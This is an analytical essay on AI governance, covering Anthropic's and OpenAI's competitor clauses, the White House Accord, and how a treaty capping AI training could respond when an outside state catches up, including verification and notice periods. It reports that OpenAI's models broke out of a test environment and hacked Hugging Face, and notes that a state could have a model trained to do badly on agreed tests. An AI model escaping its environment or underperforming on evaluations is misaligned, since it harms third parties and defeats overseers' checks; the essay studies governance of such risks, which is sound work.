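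Anthropic will also have to judge whether a model is "highly capable". The policy applies this term to AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This estimate doesn't settle whether the second test has been met, though it sounds close, because the policy looks at overall progress and compares it with the pace without significant AI help. Anthropic revised the test in July and admitted that it had been hard to define.

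The appendix gives no figure for a "significant lead" either. According to WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If a few months is not a significant lead, the duty in the first row will seldom apply. Even if it is, the duty will not last long, because each month of delay uses up a month of the lead it depends on.

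### Whether the change was justified

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to society depends on every developer, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. By contrast, under a strict reading of the supreme-interests clause, a state may leave a treaty only because of events that have already endangered its supreme interests.

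This argument assumes that a developer who pauses has little influence on the others. But Amodei puts considerable weight on such influence. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic aims for a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices attract staff and push other companies to match them. If he is right, an unconditional promise to pause would have put some pressure on competitors, and Anthropic gave up part of that pressure.

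Supporters of the old policy also valued it because it seemed to bind the company before the temptation to race became strong. Anthropic could answer that it was always free to revise the policy, and that rivals would have given little weight to a promise they did not expect it to keep. That is a fair point about rivals, but a weaker answer to the public, because the public could have checked whether Anthropic had paused when it said it would. Under the new wording, Anthropic can end a delay by concluding that it no longer has a significant lead, and outsiders will find that conclusion hard to dispute.

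### Pauses that did not depend on rivals

Neither company is known to have used its competitor rules to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using its "marginal risk" clause, and does not appear to have done so. But if other developers' models have influenced OpenAI's ordinary decisions through the assessment of baseline risk, there might be no public sign of it.

The restraint that the companies showed in 2026 did not depend on what their rivals did. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing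 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended. OpenAI stated no condition about what competitors were doing.

In September OpenAI went further and suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It has since held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says the suspension hurt its competitive position, and that it must make such safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If OpenAI does not know that, it cannot rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, so it could not properly use its own clause for loosening safety rules when a rival goes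 ahead.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company's position.

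These decisions count against the claim that no developer will hold back while its rivals carry on, but they are weak evidence about longer restraint. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its models had attacked another company and might do so again whatever its competitors did. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, but a year's pause would use up all of it and let others pass. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He seems willing to accept a short delay whatever rivals do, but not a long one.

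### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

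IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the accord's text. None of the quoted passages makes a company's duties depend on what other companies or countries do. The signatories declare that every company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and that they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required".

A promise to undergo audits is easier to make without conditions because a company can pay for an audit and keep building at the same speed. A competitor therefore gains little by refusing to sign the accord. The companies also kept a good deal of discretion over the audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

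### How company rules differ from treaties

A company writes its own rule, decides when the exception applies, and can change the text. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group's independence and the quality of the evidence it receives both matter. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

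States also judged for themselves whether to use the naval escalator clauses, but they had to notify the other parties, who could then build more ships too. OpenAI's competitors gave up nothing in exchange for its promise, so if OpenAI lowers its safeguards, they gain no right in return and cannot object that it has broken an agreement with them.

A company can change its rule instead of claiming an exception. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, while a state leaving an arms control treaty usually has to wait several months. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

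A competitor clause therefore gives a company little freedom that it did not already have, and may even restrict it slightly. If OpenAI quietly weakened its safeguards because of a rival, critics could show that it had ignored its own published conditions. That could hurt its reputation, but the threat of such harm is a much smaller deterrent than the risk that another state will start building too.

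Both companies now want rules that would cover their competitors. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage, though InfoCom notes that they did not say how the standards would be enforced. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. He argues that voluntary action by individual companies is not enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

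An American law of this kind would bind every developer in the United States, and none of them could amend it alone. But it would not control what Chinese developers train in China, so Congress would have to decide whether to loosen the American limits if those developers caught up. Amodei estimates that this might take only six to twelve months.

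## Deciding that an outside AI system is comparable

Any rule that loosens a limit because an outsider has caught up needs a definition of catching up, and no agreed definition exists. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down. None had a clear answer, and Qian argues that perceived threats influence their judgement more than measurements do.

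Suppose again that A and B cap training at 10²⁵ FLOP and C stays outside. Under their treaty, C's system could count as comparable if its training exceeds the cap, if it performs about as well as their own best model, or if it reaches a fixed level of ability that they both fear. The same model might meet one of these criteria and fail another. The drafters also have to choose whether A and B will look at the compute C used, the chips and electricity it has, its model's test scores, or the model's release or use.

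### Training compute

Compute is a single number in the same unit as the cap. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each token, or piece of text) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the figure at 3.4 × 10²⁴.

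That calculation depends on DeepSeek's own figures. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but can't tell from the weights how much text it was trained on. If C publishes neither figure, A has to guess from the chips C seems to have. In principle, this trigger takes effect during the training run, as soon as the total passes 10²⁵, but A might learn the total only after C released the model, or never.

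Even an exact figure for training compute can be a poor guide to a system's capabilities. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. It has also judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5.

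A comparison with firmer estimates is more worrying for A and B. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145.1 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Grok 3, released nine months earlier, scored 138.7 after about eighty times as much. Grok 3 would have triggered a clause with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but Kimi K2 Thinking would not have, despite its higher score.

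The treaty would also have to specify which stages of training count. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. The share for post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused, would rise from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. If the trigger covered only pretraining, C could stay below it and do most of its training after pretraining.

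### Chips and electricity

A and B could instead monitor C's capacity to train a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a secret data centre may be hard to detect and a model can be trained across several sites. A would know how many chips its own companies had sold to C, and could also use customs records and satellite images of construction.

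This trigger gives the most warning, because C needs the chips and a powered building before it can start training. It is also the least direct measure of what A and B care about. C may have bought the chips to run existing models for hospitals and banks, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips are used for that or for training.

A small project could also escape notice. At the efficiency developers usually achieve, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁵ operations. They would draw roughly 7 megawatts including cooling, a small load for a data centre, and C could divide them among several sites.

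National electricity figures are little help in deciding whether an outside system is comparable. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China's main shortage is of advanced chips.

Counting the chips on C's territory is unreliable too, because C's developers can rent chips elsewhere. Chinese companies have done this in other Asian countries. The developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) reportedly delayed releases after losing access to advanced chips, as Washington tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (late November 2026). A treaty would therefore have to assign rented chips to whoever uses them, which requires records from the data centres' owners.

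If C makes its own chips, A and B can no longer track the supply chain either. DeepSeek is already trying to switch to Huawei chips. The chip trigger therefore works best against outsiders who buy chips from A and B, which could slow them by refusing to sell.

### Measured capability

A test score is the closest measure A and B can get of whether C's system is comparable. They can test the model without C's consent if C publishes its weights or sells access to it over the internet, but not if C keeps it inside a ministry.

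Scores depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

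CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If the first had an even chance at some task, the second would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. A treaty could define a comparable system as one within 200 points of the parties' best.

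The software around a model also affects its score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks this is probably due to differences in the instructions given to the model, the software that runs it and the amount of text it may process. A and B would need to agree on the software, the tasks and the computing allowed per attempt before anyone tested C's model.

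But a fixed test becomes less reliable over time. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind. The testers then have to change the test, which can change the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Newer American models account for part of the wider gap, but Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had also changed its method and that Chinese models did worse on the added tests.

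C could manipulate a capability trigger in either direction. Its companies have commercial reasons to make a model look strong, which might unjustifiably release A and B from their obligations. If C's government wanted A and B to stay capped, it could have a public model trained to do badly on the agreed tests.

### What "within six months of the frontier" would mean

Several organisations express the gap between developers in months, usually by counting the time from a leading developer's release of a model to the release of an outside model that performs equally well. Epoch AI found, in data running to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

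In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a company network, it matched a model almost seven months old. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

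Under a trigger set at six months, these measurements would give the following answers:

| Measurement | Outside system | Lag | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average | Usually not |
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | Yes |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | No |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average | Yes |
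| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Yes |
| UK AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | No |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware in November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Narrowly not |

So in early December 2026 a six-month trigger would probably not have fired on the newest general measure, though it might have earlier in the year. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American companies block distillation. Other measures give different results. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

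Whether the clause takes effect depends heavily on the number of months chosen. On Epoch's figures, a three-month trigger would never have fired against China between 2023 and 2025, and a fifteen-month trigger would have fired on the first day. The gap moves above and below six months, so a clause set there would switch on and off.

Converting months into points does not avoid this problem. The leading score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six months is worth about 7 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about 6 points below OpenAI's best public model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost 8 points. Measured against OpenAI's models, C would have had a comparable system for three days. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than either gap, although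 some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike.

Measuring an outside state's lag in months has a worse flaw once a cap on the parties' AI progress works. Suppose the cap stops all progress by parties A and B in January 2027, and C, an outside state, matches their best model in January 2029. C's new model performs like one that is two years old, so this measure puts C two years behind even though it has caught up. The treaty would need to compare C's model with the parties' best current model, or with a fixed score.

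Using these lags also assumes that China is outside the agreement. If China and the United States were both parties, the most relevant outsider might be France. Mistral Medium 3, a French model, scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level that OpenAI had passed about eight months earlier. But Epoch's range for the model is wide enough that the true lag could have been more than two years.

### Release or use

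The parties could wait until C releases a comparable system or uses one, for instance in a cyberattack. The reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol worked this way, freeing a state from the ban only when an enemy or its allies used gas.

A public release reveals a system without any investigation, but by then C already has it. C may have had it for some time, because developers often don't publish models as soon as they finish them. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. UK AISI notes that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or monitor its use.

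Secret use is much harder to establish. A victim of a cyberattack may not know which country was responsible, let alone which model. C's military could use a system for planning or research without anyone outside noticing. Researchers have given secret use less attention than training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work.

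C largely controls this trigger, because it can delay a release for as long as A and B's restraint is useful to it. It could also publish a model early to break up their agreement.

### When the outsider's system came from a party

C might also have obtained its model from A instead of building it. On 5 August 2025 the American company OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1 had been the first model to pass that score, less than eight months earlier. If the trigger counted any system up to eight months behind the frontier as comparable, every state with a few suitable chips would have had a comparable system that day.

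A party that disliked the cap could let a domestic company publish a strong model, point out that C now had it, and claim that the cap no longer bound it. The Vienna Convention addresses a similar problem by barring a party from invoking a fundamental change of circumstances that results from its own breach. An AI agreement could go further and bar a party from relying on any model that its own developers had released or leaked. The other party, B, should probably keep the right to rely on such a model, since B did not cause the problem.

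Distillation is harder to deal with because the source of a system's capabilities is in dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. A company that trains on another model's outputs may also have used ordinary data and its own research, so distillation is often a matter of degree.

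Distillation also affects what a high score means. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so far behind American models on cyberattacks. If C's model is partly a copy, it may do well on tasks like those whose answers it copied but struggle to go beyond them. A could then slow C down by protecting its own models better, without changing the cap.

If A and B mainly fear falling behind, they could reasonably discount a borrowed system, because C may be unable to build the next one without their help. They could not reasonably discount it if they fear what a single dangerous system could do.

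### What is visible from outside, and what needs inspectors

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about how the parties could check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors: checking that the computing a state declares is what it claims to be, and checking that the state has no undeclared computing. Because C declares nothing, A and B would face only the second task, which is harder.

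Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's use of power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe, intelligence work is the only one they say might be feasible for one state acting alone. But its effectiveness is unclear, and other states would find the results hard to check. Installing the devices and sensors requires access to the site, and interviews require access to the staff. A whistleblower might leave C and talk to A, but A could not count on it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and published information as supplements to the six methods.

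Chip features might help A if it sold C the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay before each response limits how far the chip can be from the server. A would not need access to C's buildings, but the chips would need much better protection against tampering, and A would learn nothing from them about what C was training.

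Inspectors could count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure they stayed there, but it would still be difficult to tell what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can distinguish a large training run from other work when a government is trying to hide the run, though temporary access to the code would help. C could also give testers a weaker model in place of an unreleased one, so they would need proof that its weights were the same as those C used elsewhere.

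Arms control has usually had firmer evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that missile and warhead inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while no equivalent exists for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. Assessing a model's abilities has the same problem, but chips are physical objects, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the likely similarities between nuclear and AI agreements.

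A and B do have some information about outside projects, however. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Judging from Kimi K2 Thinking, it may change first for outsiders content to stay a few months behind the frontier.

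A party could treat C's secrecy as evidence, as the United States did with Japan in 1938. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption is weaker for C, which never agreed to inspections and may simply be protecting its companies' trade secrets.

### Who makes the finding

If each party decides alone whether an outside system is comparable, it can act on intelligence that it doesn't want to share, and no rival can block the decision. But it can also decide whatever suits it, as the naval escalator clause allowed Japan to do in 1936.

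A vote or a panel reduces this risk but may miss a real danger. Suppose that an agreement has three parties. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that C has a comparable system when it does not, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing when it does. If the parties judge independently, the results are:

| Who must agree | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real case |
|---|---|---|
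| Any one party | 27% | 99% |
| Two of the three | 3% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

On these numbers, a majority vote is the best compromise. With ten parties and the same error rates, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm would be 65 per cent, so letting any one party decide alone becomes riskier as more parties join the agreement.

Real parties would not judge independently, though. Allies share intelligence and make the same mistakes, and governments may vote according to whether they want to build. Votes can also be slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear site in August 2002. Although Iran was a party to the relevant treaty and had admitted inspectors, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally find it in breach of its obligations until September 2005.

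An expert body would decide faster if it had its tests ready. UK AISI and CAISI came close to this in July 2026, when they jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release. But they belong to allied governments, and China would not readily accept CAISI as neutral, because CAISI's role includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and supporting American leadership in AI.

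That interest does not always favor the same result. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was eight months behind made American developers look good, but under a non-party clause it would have kept the American cap in place, while DeepSeek's more generous figures would have lifted it. An agency eager to start building would want to find that China was close.

A and B could split the decision between experts and governments. Experts from both countries would report whether C's model had passed the agreed score and how confident they were. The governments would then vote on whether the model threatened them, which is a political judgement that a test can't settle. Neither government could cite a strong foreign model as a reason to end the cap unless the experts agreed that it had passed, and the experts would not have to decide whether the cap should end.

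### Sharing evidence and correcting false alarms

Test results are the easiest evidence to share. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the tests, the number of attempts and the margins of error, and discloses that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. B's scientists could repeat the public tests. Private tests are harder to share because they lose their value if the tasks leak to a developer.

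Intelligence is even harder to verify. A may have a source inside C's laboratory whom it would expose by showing B the evidence. B then has to trust A's summary, which can be wrong. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. An agreement could let secret intelligence start an inquiry but require some evidence that the other parties can check before the cap loosens.

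Kimi K3 also provides a recent example of how a false alarm might arise. On 17 July, the day after its release, the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced the end of the American advantage. The model had beaten the leading American ones in tests of designing web pages and other visible parts of software. Six days later UK AISI and CAISI reported that it was far behind on cyberattacks:

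- It averaged 17 steps of the 32-step intrusion, against 28.5 for the leading American models.
- It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at exploiting software flaws, while the leading models did so in about 20.
- It completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, which four closed models had already done.

Both accounts could be accurate, because they concern different abilities. A government that wanted to be released from its obligations could have cited the first and announced a new training run before considering the second. Kimi K3 also fell on the general index, from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, as other developers released new models.

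A treaty could make such errors easier to correct by treating the first finding as provisional. The experts would test the model again once its weights were public or a second laboratory had examined it, and the finding would expire unless they confirmed it. The treaty could also give C a right to respond to the finding. An outsider with a weak model has a reason to let testers in if their report would keep A and B under their cap.

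States may still correct a mistaken estimate too late. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had at most a couple of dozen, but by then the United States was well into a large missile programme. States can also underestimate a rival's weapons, as other naval powers did when they underestimated the size of the Japanese battleship Yamato by more than a quarter.

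### The four triggers compared

A and B could use more than one trigger. Growth in C's stock of chips could start an inquiry and give the experts time to prepare, and a confirmed test score could be the condition for loosening the cap. A and B would still need a rule for a model that C never lets anyone test, and would probably have to rely on intelligence reports and a vote in that case.

| Trigger | How early | How clear | How easy to manipulate |
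|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | During training in principle, but often after release in practice | One number, usually a rough estimate, which can miss efficient models | Fairly easy: C can understate its training data or shift work to a stage that doesn't count |
| Chips or power | Earliest, often many months before a model exists | Large sites and imported chips are visible, but their purpose is not | Hard with imported chips, easier with rented or home-made ones |
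| Measured capability | Once testers can use the model | Good if the parties fix the method in advance, poor otherwise | Easy in both directions: developers can train for the tests, or C can hide what a model can do |
| Release or use | Latest, when C already has the system | Very clear for a public release, poor for secret use | Easy: C chooses the date, and a party can cause the event by publishing its own model |

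## What lapses, how fast, and how it is restored

Suppose the experts have confirmed that C's model passes the agreed score. The cap holds A and B to 10²⁵ FLOP, and C used about 3 × 10²⁵. The treaty still has to specify how much of A and B's restraint ends, how soon, and what restores it.

### From talks to withdrawal

The mildest response is consultation, which leaves every limit in place. B can examine A's evidence, and the two can look for ways to slow C down, such as cutting off its chip supply. The talks have to be quick. Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. But C has no duty to answer anyone, and if the treaty offers nothing beyond talks, a frightened party may skip them and withdraw.

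A and B could instead raise the cap to 3 × 10²⁵ for every party. Neither would gain an advantage over the other, and both would know the new cap. The drawback is a larger number of dangerous models. In a treaty with ten parties, one model in C could lead to ten more, including some in states that C does not threaten.

A narrower rule would let only the party that invokes the clause exceed the cap, in proportion to how far C exceeds it. This would add one stronger model instead of ten, but it would put that party ahead of the others. France accepted such a gap in battleships in 1938, but it did not expect to fight Britain or the United States. The United States and China would hardly accept one between themselves, so between rivals the narrow rule would probably end up raising the limit for everyone.

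The parties could also suspend one duty completely, such as the training cap, for as long as C's model was ahead, and keep the rest of the treaty. That is simpler than calculating a new limit, but B would no longer know how far A meant to go. Russia did the reverse in February 2023 with New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It suspended inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the numerical limits. American officials later reported that they could not confirm Russia was still under the warhead limit. A and B would know more about each other if they lifted the cap and kept inspections than if they kept the cap and suspended inspections and data exchanges.

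If every duty is suspended, little of the treaty remains in operation, but the parties can resume it without negotiating and ratifying a new one. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* describes the Vienna Convention's default rules on ending treaties. The Convention also covers suspension, and under Article 72 parties must refrain during that time from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. Training a much stronger model is arguably such an act, so a treaty that allowed suspension because of C would need to permit that training expressly.

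A party that withdraws is freed from its duties but loses its right to inspect the others, and it may find it hard to return. The United States was outside the Paris climate agreement for only three and a half months in 2020 and 2021, because the president could rejoin without a Senate vote. (It left again in January 2026.) An agreement capping AI would probably be much harder to rejoin if it needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

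Raising the limit for every party, up to a stated ceiling, seems the best of these responses for A and B. C's progress means they may need stronger models, but it gives neither of them a reason to hide its data centres from the other.

### Duties that should outlast the cap

Inspection matters more once the limit has risen. If A may train with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B needs to know that A has not gone to 3 × 10²⁶. Without inspectors, each would have to plan for the other exceeding the limit, and they would end up racing each other as well as C. Inspection is also the duty that parties are most likely to resist, because inspectors might learn how a rival's newest model works. Counting chips and recording how long they run reveal less than examining code, so the treaty could limit inspectors to those checks during the relaxation, though parties would then be less certain that the others were complying.

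Incident reporting should continue because the parties would be training models stronger than any they had handled. If one of A's models escapes its test environment, B can check its own models for the same fault, and the warning gives C no advantage.

The duty to protect model weights serves the same purpose as the clause. A and B raise the limit to stay level with C or ahead of it, and they would lose that benefit at once if a thief copied A's new model for C.

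Some treaty duties continue after a party withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, applies to existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves (Huikuri 2023). An AI agreement could likewise require a departing party to keep guarding the weights of models it trained as a member. The remaining parties could not easily verify this once their inspectors had left, but the departing party would usually want to guard its models anyway.

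### How much notice treaties require

Treaties provide for withdrawal far more often than for temporary relief. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements have withdrawal clauses, while 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a party set a duty aside without leaving. A clause that raises a cap because of C is closer to an escape clause, but most of the precedents on timing come from withdrawal clauses.

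| Agreement | Time between notice and release |
|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty (1930), escalator clause | None |
| London Naval Treaty (1936), escalator clause | 3 months, with consultation |
| Partial nuclear test ban (1963) | 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
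| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) and START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 6 months |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996, not in force) | 6 months |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines (1997) | 6 months, longer during an armed conflict |
| Fourth Hague Convention (1907) | 1 year |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, and no notice in the first three years |
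| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, longer during an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, and no release before the end of 1936 |

Finke lists several withdrawal notice periods in an appendix. He gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X requires three. His other figures match the treaty texts.

North Korea showed how a state can abuse a notice period. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, counting the days from 1993 toward the three months' notice the treaty requires. An AI agreement should require a party that suspends its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

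Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample depart from the Vienna Convention's default twelve-month notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a right to leave insures a state against changed circumstances, while a long notice period makes it harder for other members to leave suddenly for their own advantage. Governments choose long periods mainly to discourage such exits.

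A long waiting period before withdrawal normally protects the parties to an agreement, but it harms them when the danger comes from outside. If party A must wait twelve months to leave, party B has time to adjust, but C, a state outside the agreement, has the same twelve months to build comparable systems. The drafters of a non-party clause therefore have to decide how much protection against each other A and B will give up to respond to C sooner.

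### Four months, derived from data centres

Finke derives his notice period from how fast an outsider that already has the chips could build a data centre for them, whereas most proposals choose one by analogy with older treaties. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is twelve months, and the fastest completed build-out of a frontier facility took about four months. He recommends four months' notice, so that a party is free of its obligations by the time the outsider's data centre could be ready.

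He notes that a notice period of four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months would therefore not be unusual, but many of those agreements deal with subjects such as trade or the environment, where a delay of a few months rarely matters. Four months is slightly longer than the usual three months in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

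The derivation depends on several assumptions, and some of them favour C:

- A notices the construction on the first day. If A needs two months to notice, C's building could be ready two months before A is free.
- C needs a new building. A state that rents computing power abroad, or moves its chips into an existing data centre, could start training almost immediately.
- A has chips and a data centre ready for a run above the cap. If A must build one too, it will be at least four months behind C.
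- The cap is near the level of today's largest training runs. A lower cap, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, needs a much smaller site.

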